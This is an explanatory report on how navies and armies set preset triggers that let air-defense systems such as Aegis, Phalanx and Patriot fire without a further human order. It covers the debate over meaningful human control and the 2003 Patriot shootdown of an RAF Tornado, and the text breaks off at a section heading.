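# Preset triggers that hand authority from humans to automated defense systems

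## What is a preset trigger, and why would a commander use one?

A preset trigger is a condition that people set in advance. Once it is met, a machine can act without a further human order. Armed forces use such triggers mainly to defend ships, bases and vehicles against missiles, rockets and aircraft that may arrive faster than a crew can respond. The best-known American systems that use them are Aegis, the radar and missile system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot, a land-based missile battery. Both have an automatic mode, in which the system fires at any target that meets set criteria unless a person stops it.

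The technique is decades old, but the attacks it is meant to counter still occur. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the destroyer USS Spruance shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during a deployment that ended in November 2026. Two months earlier, Naval Today's *Iran targets two US Navy warships with ballistic missiles* (2026) covered Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at two American warships.

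On the night of 30 January 2024 the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that holds Yemen's capital, fired a cruise missile at the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea. American ships usually stop such missiles with interceptors at ranges of 8 miles or more. This one came within about a mile, and the senior official who confirmed the distance in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) would not discuss why. The ship's remaining defense was the Phalanx Close-In Weapon System, a radar-guided Gatling gun that can fire 4,500 rounds a minute. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, quotes an estimate by Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, that the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour and that a burst of two or three seconds destroyed it roughly four seconds before impact. At that speed a missile covers a mile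 in six seconds, which leaves a sailor time to do little more than press a button. Lendon does not report whether the gun fired in its automatic mode or on a sailor's command.

### The parts of a trigger

In an invented example, a crew sets a gun to fire at any object that comes within 2 km of the ship while closing at more than 200 meters per second. The rule sets thresholds for distance and closing speed, and the trigger activates when the object crosses both. It authorizes only firing this gun at that object, not any wider action such as a strike on whoever launched it. A sailor at the console may be able to veto the shot with a hold-fire button. Control returns to people only when the sailor switches the mode off, though a designer could instead make the authority expire after ten minutes or after the first burst.

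Each part can fail on its own. The measured quantities are only a proxy for whether the object is attacking, so a friendly jet flying low and fast toward the ship could satisfy the same rule. A veto is worth little if the engagement ends before anyone can use it. A trigger with no condition for returning control can stay active long after the danger that justified it has passed.

Stock exchange circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move by a set percentage, have the same parts. Because the thresholds and prices are public, researchers can study these triggers in far more detail than any navy allows. Nuclear forces have had to consider whether subordinates or machines may act when leaders cannot, and a single error there could do more harm than all the failures of air defense combined.

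### Switching a mode on, and firing within it

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The phrase "once activated" separates a person's decision to activate the system from the decision to fire. A commander who enables an automatic mode judges how likely an attack is over the next minutes or hours and who else is in the air. The firing rule then applies to one object at a time and reflects the wider situation only as far as its criteria include it.

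The attack on the frigate USS Stark shows what happens when nobody makes the first decision. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the ship in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired a weapon. The official investigation, released by the US Navy (2018), found that the Stark's Phalanx gun stayed in stand-by throughout because neither the officer running the ship's defense nor the technician on watch changed its mode. The sailor assigned to the gun had left for the toilet about twenty minutes before. The crew had time to respond, since their radar had found the Mirage at 20:58 and the first missile struck at about 21:09, but they did not expect an attack. Iraq was almost an ally, its aircraft flew past American ships every day, and the watch assumed that this one would pass too.

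*Stark Report*, a U.S. Naval Institute article on the investigations, argues that the officer should have put the Phalanx on automatic at 21:05, when the Mirage turned toward the ship. That might not have been enough. The article concedes that the missiles came in near the edge of the arc the gun could cover, and the Navy's investigators found that the gun had intermittently failed one of its operability tests. But because the gun was in stand-by, the quality of its firing rule made no difference.

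Four years later, during the Gulf War, the crew of the battleship USS Missouri did the opposite. They switched all four Phalanxes from standby to automatic engagement as an Iraqi Silkworm missile approached, according to TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. None of the Phalanxes fired, and an escort, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, intercepted the missile with two of its own missiles.

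A handover in which no person has switched anything on is therefore much rarer than the phrase "automated trigger" suggests. Even a naval mine needs someone to lay it. In most air defenses, people knowingly give up the decision on the individual shot, at a time they choose. When such a system hits the wrong target, an investigation needs to cover both whether anyone should have enabled the mode at that time and place and whether the rule it followed was sound.

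### Tracks and identification

A firing rule applies to a track, the system's running record of one detected object's position, speed and assigned identity. The record can be wrong even when the radar works perfectly. On the night of the Stark attack, an American radar plane had labeled the Mirage as track 2202, an Iraqi military aircraft, and shared that label with ships in the Gulf. When the Stark's own radar picked up the aircraft, an operator marked the return with a new symbol for an unknown, so one aircraft had two entries with different identities. A person can reconcile such entries, but a rule that treats unknown aircraft differently from known ones would have applied to the same Mirage in two ways.

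Air defenses identify a track partly through IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a Patriot crew queries the aircraft and, if its identity remains unknown, can call up its flight history or turn to outside sources such as radar planes. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence may come from an enemy, a neutral aircraft without the military codes, or a friend whose equipment has failed. Missiles never reply, so software has to recognize them by how they fly. When missiles are expected, it may therefore misclassify a silent aircraft on a steep or fast course as a missile.

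Knowing who is flying an aircraft also does not show what the pilot intends to do. The Stark's crew correctly identified the Mirage's nationality but misjudged the pilot's intentions, a mistake that no IFF reply could have corrected.

### In, on and out of the loop

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sort weapons by what the human does when the weapon selects and engages a target:

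- With a human **in the loop**, a person has chosen the specific target or group of targets, even if the missile then steers itself.
- With a human **on the loop**, the system selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can halt it.
- With a human **out of the loop**, the system selects and engages targets and nobody can monitor or stop it. Their example is the Israeli Harpy, which flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives on any enemy radar it finds.

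The terms describe the person's position, not how sophisticated the machine is, so even a mine with a simple mechanical switch counts as "out of the loop."

Air defenses usually offer a choice between the first two arrangements. In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes an engagement and fires only if a person approves, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the human is on the loop, which engineers also call supervisory control. Bertuccelli calls the two arrangements "management by consent" and "management by exception". If a distracted or overwhelmed crew does nothing, the system holds its fire under management by consent but shoots under management by exception.

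Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defenses with a human on the loop, and found that all of these defenses protected occupied bases or vehicles and targeted objects rather than people. They consider this use narrow and defensible, but grant that a supervisor may be unable to prevent the first wrong engagement and may only be able to stop the system from continuing. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) draw the opposite conclusion from much the same starting point. They count air defense systems in at least 89 militaries and argue that these systems have moved operators from active control to passive supervision, which is no longer meaningful at the speeds involved.

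The disagreement is largely about where to look for control. Bode and Watts have the stronger argument about the single shot, because on the timings Schuster gave for the Gravely, a supervisor would have had about six seconds to notice an error, understand it and act on it. People do keep real control over when the mode is on and which criteria it applies, but this control depends on their having foreseen, before the engagement, the kinds of object that might meet those criteria.

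### The time budget

The case for giving up the single shot rests on arithmetic. Radar travels in nearly straight lines, so a missile skimming the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is quite close. From a height *h*, the horizon lies at a distance of about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by using four-thirds of the true radius. With heights in meters and distance in kilometers, the range at which a radar can first see a target becomes

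distance ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height).

For an antenna 20 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, that gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers this distance in 92 seconds, and one flying at 800 meters per second covers it in 35 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. They have to destroy the missile well away from the ship, because the wreckage keeps flying toward it. Schuster told Lendon that about 2 percent of the debris might reach the ship when a Phalanx hits a subsonic missile, and up to 70 percent when the missile is supersonic. The interceptor also needs time to fly out. An interceptor averaging 1,000 meters per second would take 12 seconds to reach a missile 12 km away, which is near the short end of the ranges at which interceptors usually work.

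| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the radar horizon to the ship | 92 s | 35 s |
| From the radar horizon to the 12 km point | 52 s | 20 s |
| Interceptor's flight to that point | 12 s | 12 s |
| Left for detecting, identifying, deciding and launching | 40 s | 8 s |

By comparison, Bertuccelli roughly estimates that a Patriot crew needs 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 to verify and identify the target, and 20 to select a launcher and load data into the missile, for a total of at least 50 seconds. A ship's crew expecting an attack may well be faster, and even a crew slower than this could still stop the subsonic missile closer to the ship. The supersonic missile leaves almost no time to wait for human approval.

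Besides automation, a ship can gain time by detecting a missile from farther away. Doubling the antenna's height to 40 m helps little, since it extends the horizon only to about 35 km. But a radar plane at 9,000 m can in principle detect the same missile from 400 km away, and the Stark's crew learned of the Mirage from a radar plane an hour before the attack.

Ballistic missiles climb far above the horizon, so radar can find them earlier in their flight, but they come down much faster. Bertuccelli gives total flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud and six to seven for its Al Hussein. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, said in an interview that he could see a Houthi ballistic missile one to two minutes out, and that he had 9 to 15 seconds of that time to decide what to do (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*).

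His ship and three others had by then shot down more than a dozen of these missiles, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*, and both officers in the interview described the choice as the captain's. So a practiced crew facing one missile at a time can apparently keep a person in the loop with only seconds to decide, and the claim that speed alone makes this physically impossible is too strong.

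When several missiles arrive at once, a commander has even less time to decide on each. A captain who has 40 seconds in all and takes 10 seconds over each missile has no time left for the fifth. The 2012 weapons directive of the US Department of Defense, since replaced, allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which covers both short warning and large numbers. Not every large attack is a saturation attack. Task & Purpose describes a Houthi attack with twelve drones and two cruise missiles that lasted ten hours, an average of one weapon every 43 minutes. A commander could handle most of such an attack in semi-automatic mode and switch to automatic only when several tracks close at once. Leaving the system in automatic for all ten hours would avoid the need to switch, but it would expose every friendly aircraft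 that passed to the firing rule.

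## How do Aegis warships and close-range defenses fire without a further human order?

Before a deployment, an Aegis crew writes doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that set which tracks get which automatic response. Under these rules, the ship can fire on its own at one kind of object and wait for approval before firing at another. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, describes doctrine as inserted by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions to threats". A close-range gun such as the Phalanx gives its crew much less choice, and a system that protects a tank gives almost none.

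### From radar return to launch

The ship's main radar has flat, fixed panels that steer their beams electronically, so it can search for new objects, follow known ones and guide missiles at the same time. It can handle more than 100 targets, according to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a Navy commander. The ship's Command and Decision computer merges data from the radar and other sensors into one file of tracks (Watermolen, 2025, *The shield of the fleet*).

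The computer also works out what each object probably is. It uses the object's position, course and speed, whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water, and whether it has answered an IFF query. If an object moves like an aircraft and answers on a military IFF channel, the computer can identify it as American. A fast, low object that does not answer looks more like a missile.

Next, Command and Decision compares the track with the doctrine statements active at that moment. If one of them authorizes an engagement, a second computer, the Weapon Control System, calculates when to fire and where the interceptor and the target will meet.

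The system also has to match weapons to targets. Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, the company that builds Aegis, described the trade-offs in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*. A ship can fire a long-range missile to destroy a threat early, or it can wait and use something cheaper with less time to spare. Some interceptors also need the ship to point a separate radar, called an illuminator, at the target during the last part of their flight. A destroyer has three illuminators and a cruiser has four, which limits how many of these interceptors the ship can guide to their targets at once. Newer missiles with their own radar ease that limit. The ship's mode then determines whether a person has to order the launch.

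### The four modes

In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) describes watching a crew demonstrate the modes in a simulator at the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia. Captain Pete Galluch, the center's commander, played the ship's captain, and the crew fired at one simulated target at a time.

| Mode | What the computer does | What a person does | Time to fire in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
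| Manual | Shows the track | Directs each step and presses the fire button | Well under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | Calculates part of the firing solution (how to aim and when to shoot) | Decides whether to fire | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Still has to take an action to fire | Not reported |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the criteria | Can stop the engagement | A few heartbeats |

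Despite its name, Auto SM keeps a human in the loop. Of the four modes, only Auto-Special is fully automatic.

Based on these times, a quick crew could use Semi-Auto, and perhaps even manual, within the 40 seconds that a subsonic sea-skimming missile gives them. Only Auto-Special is clearly fast enough for the 8 seconds that a supersonic one gives them. However, the simulator crew knew a target was coming and had nothing else to do.

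Galluch favors automation more because of the number of threats than because of their speed. He told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two missiles. But a watch of ten or twelve people that is also directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off small boats can miss a missile when cruise missiles come in from several directions.

Calabrese, who works for the manufacturer, went further and said that there is "really no time for the operator to be in the loop". That claim is too broad, as the captain of the USS Mason showed in the Red Sea. Calabrese is more credible when he says that Aegis has in theory been able to run fully autonomously since its early days, so the crew decides how much of that capacity to use.

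### What a doctrine statement contains

Montgomery uses a 1987 engineering article to list the fields that a doctrine statement can use. They include the track's range, bearing, altitude, course and speed, whether it is moving toward the ship, its identity, its IFF response, its category (air, surface or subsurface), and its closest point of approach, which is how close the object would come to the ship if it held its course. Current versions may have more fields.

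The statement below and its numbers are invented. Navies have good reason to keep the real values secret, since an attacker who knew the altitude limit could fly just above it.

> If an air track is unknown or hostile, gives no valid IFF reply, lies on a bearing between 240° and 300°, is less than 25 km away, flies below 100 m and faster than 250 m/s, and will pass within 2 km of the ship, engage it under Auto-Special.

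| Condition | Track 1: anti-ship missile | Track 2: friendly jet with broken IFF |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown or hostile | Unknown: met | Unknown: met |
| No valid IFF reply | Silent: met | Silent: met |
| Bearing 240° to 300° | 265°: met | 280°: met |
| Range under 25 km | 24.9 km: met | 20 km: met |
| Altitude under 100 m | 5 m: met | 300 m: **not met** |
| Speed over 250 m/s | 300 m/s: met | 260 m/s: met |
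| Passes within 2 km | 0.1 km: met | 1 km: met |
| Result | The ship fires | The ship holds its fire |

The missile comes over the radar horizon at about 28 km and crosses the 25 km threshold ten seconds later. If the interceptor launches immediately and averages 1,000 meters per second, it meets the missile 19 seconds later, about 19 km from the ship. Until then, the crew can still destroy the interceptor in flight.

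The jet is safe only because of its altitude. If the pilot descends to 90 meters, the track meets every condition and the ship fires, even though the pilot has done nothing hostile and the computer has applied the rule correctly. A sailor who knows that the jet is due back can prevent this by changing the track's identity to friendly, which exempts it from the rule without switching anything off. The captain could also have excluded the jet by raising the speed threshold to 280 meters per second. But Schuster estimates that the Houthi missile that nearly hit the USS Gravely flew at about 270 meters per second, so the higher threshold would have excluded it too.

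### Writing and testing the rules

The officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis start writing doctrine months before a deployment, according to Galluch. They consider the mission, intelligence and region, and the captain approves the result. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may carry different doctrine statements from one bound for the western Pacific because Iranian and Chinese missiles differ.

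The crew also groups statements into packages. Some are for ordinary conditions, when there is time to examine each track. Others are for a saturation attack, and the captain can activate a whole package with one button. One statement in a package may apply Auto SM to aircraft while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning.

When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew turns the doctrine on with the weapons disabled and looks for anything in the surroundings that would make the ship fire in peacetime. In the invented example, this test would expose the problem if a silent, low-flying jet happened to pass at the time. It would be less likely to expose a combination that occurs once a year. Engineers test the system itself before it goes to sea, in simulations, at land sites and in live trials. According to Watermolen, they tell crews about known defects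 so the crews can work around them.

A larger difficulty is that many statements are active at once. Schmid, Zitzman and colleagues (2005) warned in *Next Generation Combat Systems*, a presentation from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, that working out what a combat system will do if people leave it alone "is not a trivial exercise". They noted that automation already helped to identify objects, control the radar and engage threats. One automatic rule may thus assign an identity that another rule uses as a condition for firing. If that identity is wrong, the system can fire at the wrong target even though both rules look sensible on paper.

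People who had operated Aegis similarly told Montgomery that they did not fully trust it in automatic mode, partly because they did not understand how the doctrine statements interacted. They also knew that turbulent air and a cluttered coastline can make a radar show objects that do not exist or miss ones that do. How often this happens on an Aegis ship is classified. Calabrese declined to describe in detail what the Navy's newer radar can distinguish, and the Navy let Scharre watch the drill at Dahlgren but not record the exact commands. Outsiders can therefore learn the form of a doctrine statement and who may activate it, but they cannot calculate how likely a given statement is to make the ship fire at the wrong object.

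### Who turns it on, and how the crew stops it

Only the captain can activate weapons doctrine, unless the captain delegates that authority to the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's defense during a watch. The delegation must be in writing, as part of official orders. Galluch had served for eighteen years, including on three other Aegis ships, before he took command of his own.

Even with Auto-Special active, the ship cannot fire until someone turns the Fire Inhibit Switch key to green. When the key is at red or removed, the switch cuts the electrical path to the weapons, so no software can fire them.

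In the Dahlgren demonstration, the tactical action officer kept the key at red until the simulated threat appeared, turned it to green, and turned it back to red as soon as the missiles had launched. Scharre took this as evidence that the crew had not surrendered its judgment to the machine. He was right about that engagement, because turning the key served as approval for a single shot even though the ship was in its automatic mode. In a saturation attack, the officer would have to either leave the key at green, which removes that approval, or turn it again for every missile, which loses much of the speed that Auto-Special is meant to provide.

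If an officer turns the key to red because one track looks like an airliner, the ship also stops launching at the real missiles. The crew can instead cancel the single engagement, which engineers call command by negation, or press a button to destroy the interceptor after launch. Both depend on somebody noticing the error in time. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) measures danger by how much damage a system can do before a person corrects it. By that measure, an interceptor that flies for 19 seconds is easier to control than one that flies for five, and an error against a distant track is easier to undo than one against a track close to the ship.

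### Leaving the automation off

A doctrine takes seconds to activate, and Galluch told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing the Gulf for months with none active, provided he had one written, tested and ready.

Montgomery thinks this kind of restraint may get a ship sunk. She opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer USS Nitze near a Chinese outpost in the South China Sea. The Nitze's Aegis requires an operator's permission to fire, its firing key is off, and supersonic missiles hit the ship less than five seconds after the crew sounds the alarm. She argues that the Navy treats human judgment as a safeguard against machine error without checking whether there is time to use it.

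The story is invented, but the attack on the Stark shows that a crew can leave its defenses on stand-by while a real missile approaches. Her argument is weaker on the risks of the alternative. She acknowledges that China could mistake an accidental shot from an American ship in those waters for an attack. A ship on such a patrol might pass hundreds of harmless aircraft for every missile, and Auto-Special would apply its rules to all of them. The best setting therefore depends on how likely a surprise attack is and how well the criteria separate missiles from everything else, and she has no public figures for either.

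Keeping people in charge does not guarantee a correct decision. The cruisers USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024 each shot down the wrong aircraft on a person's order.

The Mason's experience fits Galluch's practice better than Montgomery's scenario, but it does not rule out the use of Auto-Special on other ships or on worse days. A successful interception does not show which mode the ship was in, including in the 2026 fighting with Iran.

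### Guns, rockets and tanks

The Phalanx carries out most of the Aegis sequence from a single gun mount. It has its own radar and computer, and it tracks the target and its own bullets to correct its aim while firing. The US Navy wanted such a weapon after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles in 1967. According to Bode and Watts, its makers had built more than 850 for over twenty countries by 2017. A land version shoots at incoming rockets with rounds that self-destruct in the air.

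The Phalanx gun fires 75 rounds per second. If a sailor takes three seconds to notice a mistake in automatic mode and press the stop button, the gun will have fired about 225 rounds. Its firing criteria are based on how an object moves, and during the Gulf War one ship's Phalanx fired at chaff, the reflective strips ships release to mislead enemy radar.

Officials can use the word "authorize" loosely when they describe the gun. In 2014 a British defense minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that Phalanx was among the few systems that find targets without a person, but that "a human is required to authorise weapons release". He may have meant that a person approves each shot, which is semi-automatic operation, or only that a person switches the gun to automatic, after which it could fire at ten missiles in a row without another order.

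*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, names Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military has fielded a weapon. This fits Phalanx well, because its crew mainly controls when it is on. It fits Aegis less well, because each crew rewrites its firing rules for each deployment, although the designers still decide which fields those rules can contain.

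Israel's Iron Dome instead uses a rocket's predicted point of impact as its criterion. It ignores rockets heading for open ground, which saves interceptors and avoids some unnecessary shots. Observers disagree about how much the operator adds. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that any human role in systems like Iron Dome and the Phalanx amounts to accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds. But in 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, judged that both systems seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control because they shoot at munitions, work in fairly controlled settings and allow an override.

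Vehicle protection systems leave even less time. Israel's Trophy, which armies mount on tanks, detects an incoming anti-tank rocket by radar and fires a burst of metal at it. A rocket traveling at 200 meters per second covers 100 meters in half a second. In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, an interview published by the US Army, Scharre groups such systems with ship defenses because a person turns them on, supervises them and can turn them off. Tank crews do have that control, but they cannot veto a shot in half a second. The burst could hit soldiers walking beside the tank, so the decision that matters to them is whether to have the system on while they are there.

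A single small drone flying at 40 meters per second takes 25 seconds to cover the last kilometer, long enough for a gunner to look at it and approve the shot. If twelve arrive together, the gunner has about two seconds for each. Small drones are also hard to find and recognize. Bode and Watts cite media reports that Russian-made Pantsir systems in Libya struggled to intercept small, slow drones and that drones destroyed some of the systems. Watermolen reports that the Navy now uses machine learning to pick drones out of radar noise. Many counter-drone guns that appeared in 2025 and 2026 aim with cameras and image-recognition software.

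Such software may well recognize a drone better than a rule about speed and altitude, but it makes the trigger harder to inspect. A crew that reads "below 100 m" can see that the rule might also match friendly aircraft flying that low. Because the crew can't check a trained image classifier's criteria this way, it has to rely on tests with birds, friendly drones and whatever else may be in the air.

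### Can approval shrink to a veto?

The claim that operators have lost meaningful control over air defenses rests partly on Bode and Watts's catalogue of 28 systems from around the world. It covers 11 close-in systems, 11 area defenses (including Patriot and Iron Dome) and 6 ballistic missile defenses (including a version of Aegis). At least sixty countries have operated one or more of these systems. For each system, the catalogue describes the automated functions and how upgrades changed them. Where data exist, it also gives the time from detection to engagement in automatic mode and the maximum number of targets the system can track or engage at once.

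Bode and Watts use those two numbers as stand-ins for human control, reasoning that a person can judge less when the machine works faster and handles more targets. The numbers are imperfect measures, because a crew whose radar can follow 100 objects need not shoot at all of them, and a system with a five-second response time may spend years in manual mode. Some of the entries also rely on manufacturers' press releases and marketing material, which describe what a product can do but seldom how a crew uses it.

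Bode and Watts deliberately included three types of system that had shot down airliners and two that others considered unproblematic. They left out vehicle protection systems to keep the study focused. This selection is reasonable for studying how control fails, but it cannot be used to estimate the failure rate.

To describe the operator's role, they adapt a scale of five levels from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

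1. A person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack.
2. A person chooses from a list of targets that the program suggests.
3. The program selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. The program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. The program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

Bode and Watts's central argument concerns the third and fourth levels. They contend that when the system works at machine speed, approval becomes in practice a time-limited veto. The operator has seconds to respond and depends on the same software that proposed the target, so the operator has little basis for saying no. Bode and Watts place both levels "on the loop", whereas Scharre and Horowitz would put the third "in the loop", and this difference in labeling explains some of the apparent disagreement between them.

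The argument is persuasive about the quality of the judgment, since a sailor who presses a button because the screen shows a missile adds little to the computer's assessment. But if the sailor hesitates or has left the console, the ship fires only at the fourth level. If the software has misidentified an airliner, that difference may matter more than how carefully anyone deliberated.

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control. Operators need to understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the system's choice. An Aegis crew that has written and tested its own doctrine is better placed to understand target selection than one that only switches modes, though Montgomery's interviews suggest that even some Aegis operators lack this understanding. The other two conditions are hardest to meet in a saturation attack,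 which is when Auto-Special is most useful.

### Automation that rises with the threat

Officials say the degree of automation in Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield with some of its interceptors in orbit, would change during a crisis. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes Golden Dome's program manager, General Michael Guetlein, as saying in September 2026 that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can move toward more automation as the threat accelerates. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that US policy does not require a person to approve every shot.

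Gopalaswamy and Dant support the program and expect people to have no time to approve individual shots in a large attack. The system would have seconds to determine which apparent launches are decoys, which interceptor should target which missile, and which missiles to leave for a later layer of defense. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in the shield's command and control.

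The idea of raising automation after an attack begins dates back to at least 2005. Schmid and colleagues suggested that year that after the first confirmed launch of a hostile ballistic missile, commanders would probably change many settings so that the defense acted more aggressively and with less confirmation from higher command. This is a sensible compromise for a ship or base that expects repeated attacks, because people judge the ambiguous first launch and the machine handles later ones, when hostile intent is no longer in doubt.

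This arrangement suits a national shield less well. An enemy planning a nuclear strike could launch most of its missiles in the first salvo, while the defense was still on its peacetime setting. To stop that salvo, the shield would have to change over within a minute or two of the first warning, or commanders would have to raise the automation beforehand based on intelligence. Changing over on warning would make the switch depend on the sensors, so a false alarm could loosen the firing rules for everything that followed. Raising the automation beforehand could keep the system highly automatic throughout a long crisis. In his quoted remarks, Guetlein does not specify who would make the change or on what evidence.

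Golden Dome's hardware and software are still at an early stage. The first large tests focused on command-and-control software and new links between sensors and weapons, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson said in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Interceptors in orbit will have no crew to turn a key, so any human veto will have to travel over those same links.

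## What went wrong when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had targeted it. The public knows far more about these cases than about how an Aegis ship's doctrine behaves. British and American officials published summaries of their investigations, and an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s wrote about the causes of the shootdowns.

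### Two modes, one adapted from a nuclear defense

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at radar screens. A data link normally connects the battery to a battalion command post that coordinates several batteries. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the battery has the usual semi-automatic and automatic modes, and an operator can abort a missile in flight.

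John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, considered Patriot's semi-automatic mode a small step beyond the older Hawk missile system and its automatic mode a much larger one. He once asked an engineer at the main contractor where the automatic mode's logic had come from. The engineer said the designers had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American defense against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s.

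Safeguard was designed to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once a person gave the go-ahead, the computer ran most of the battle. That was reasonable for a nuclear war, in which a single missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot covers lower airspace, where missiles and friendly aircraft fly together, so its software has many more chances to mistake one for the other. Hawley also objects that Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, giving the crew few opportunities to influence an engagement in progress.

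The Safeguard story rests on one engineer's remark, but the Army's early guidance on Patriot supports the concern behind it. When Patriot entered service in January 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. Studies Hawley worked on had found that the software handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. But from 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for an operator to direct each step. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

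Patriot batteries shot down no friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, though there were anecdotal reports of near misses. Hawley says the Army came home overconfident, then reduced operator training and the experience level of its crews. He had warned about the human problems of automated air defense in a 1992 paper. After the 2003 losses, he says, a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

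### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at about 5,500 m, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The main public source on the loss is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the inquiry by a Royal Air Force (RAF) board.

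The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado descended, its flight profile met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which threatens the battery by homing in on radar emissions. The screen showed such a missile coming directly at the crew. They sent an IFF query, received no reply and fired. Their rules of engagement allowed them to shoot at anti-radiation missiles in self-defense.

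The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The RAF board concluded that they should have been much tighter and should have matched the known threat from Iraq. It published no figures, so outsiders cannot check whether tighter criteria would have excluded this descent. The match was probably brief, since the board believed that if the Patriot crew had waited to fire, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. Requiring a track to fit the profile for longer might have saved the aircraft, but it would also have given a real missile the same extra time.

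Coalition forces in Iraq identified friendly aircraft with an encrypted IFF query called Mode 4 and a simpler, unencrypted one called Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado did not respond in Mode 4, and the board found no firm evidence that it had responded to any query during its mission. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The board's best explanation was a power supply failure of a kind that the cockpit did not display. The RAF had procedures for flying with a failed IFF, but the crew could follow them only if they knew about the failure.

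The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. Their absence may have mattered little, because a power failure that disabled Mode 4 could also have disabled Mode 1.

The crew also had no quick way to ask anyone else. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so soldiers radioed the battalion through a neighboring battery. Without a data link, they lacked a wider picture of who was in the air, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

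The Patriot operators had about a minute to decide. Bertuccelli estimated that the whole sequence from detection to launch takes at least 50 seconds. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, with little on Iraqi weapons or how to recognize false alarms.

US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF failure. The RAF board identified eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures.

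The wider list of causes is more useful for preventing such shootdowns, because some identification friend or foe (IFF) sets will fail in any large air campaign, even when every soldier follows orders.

### Conflicting accounts of the Tornado

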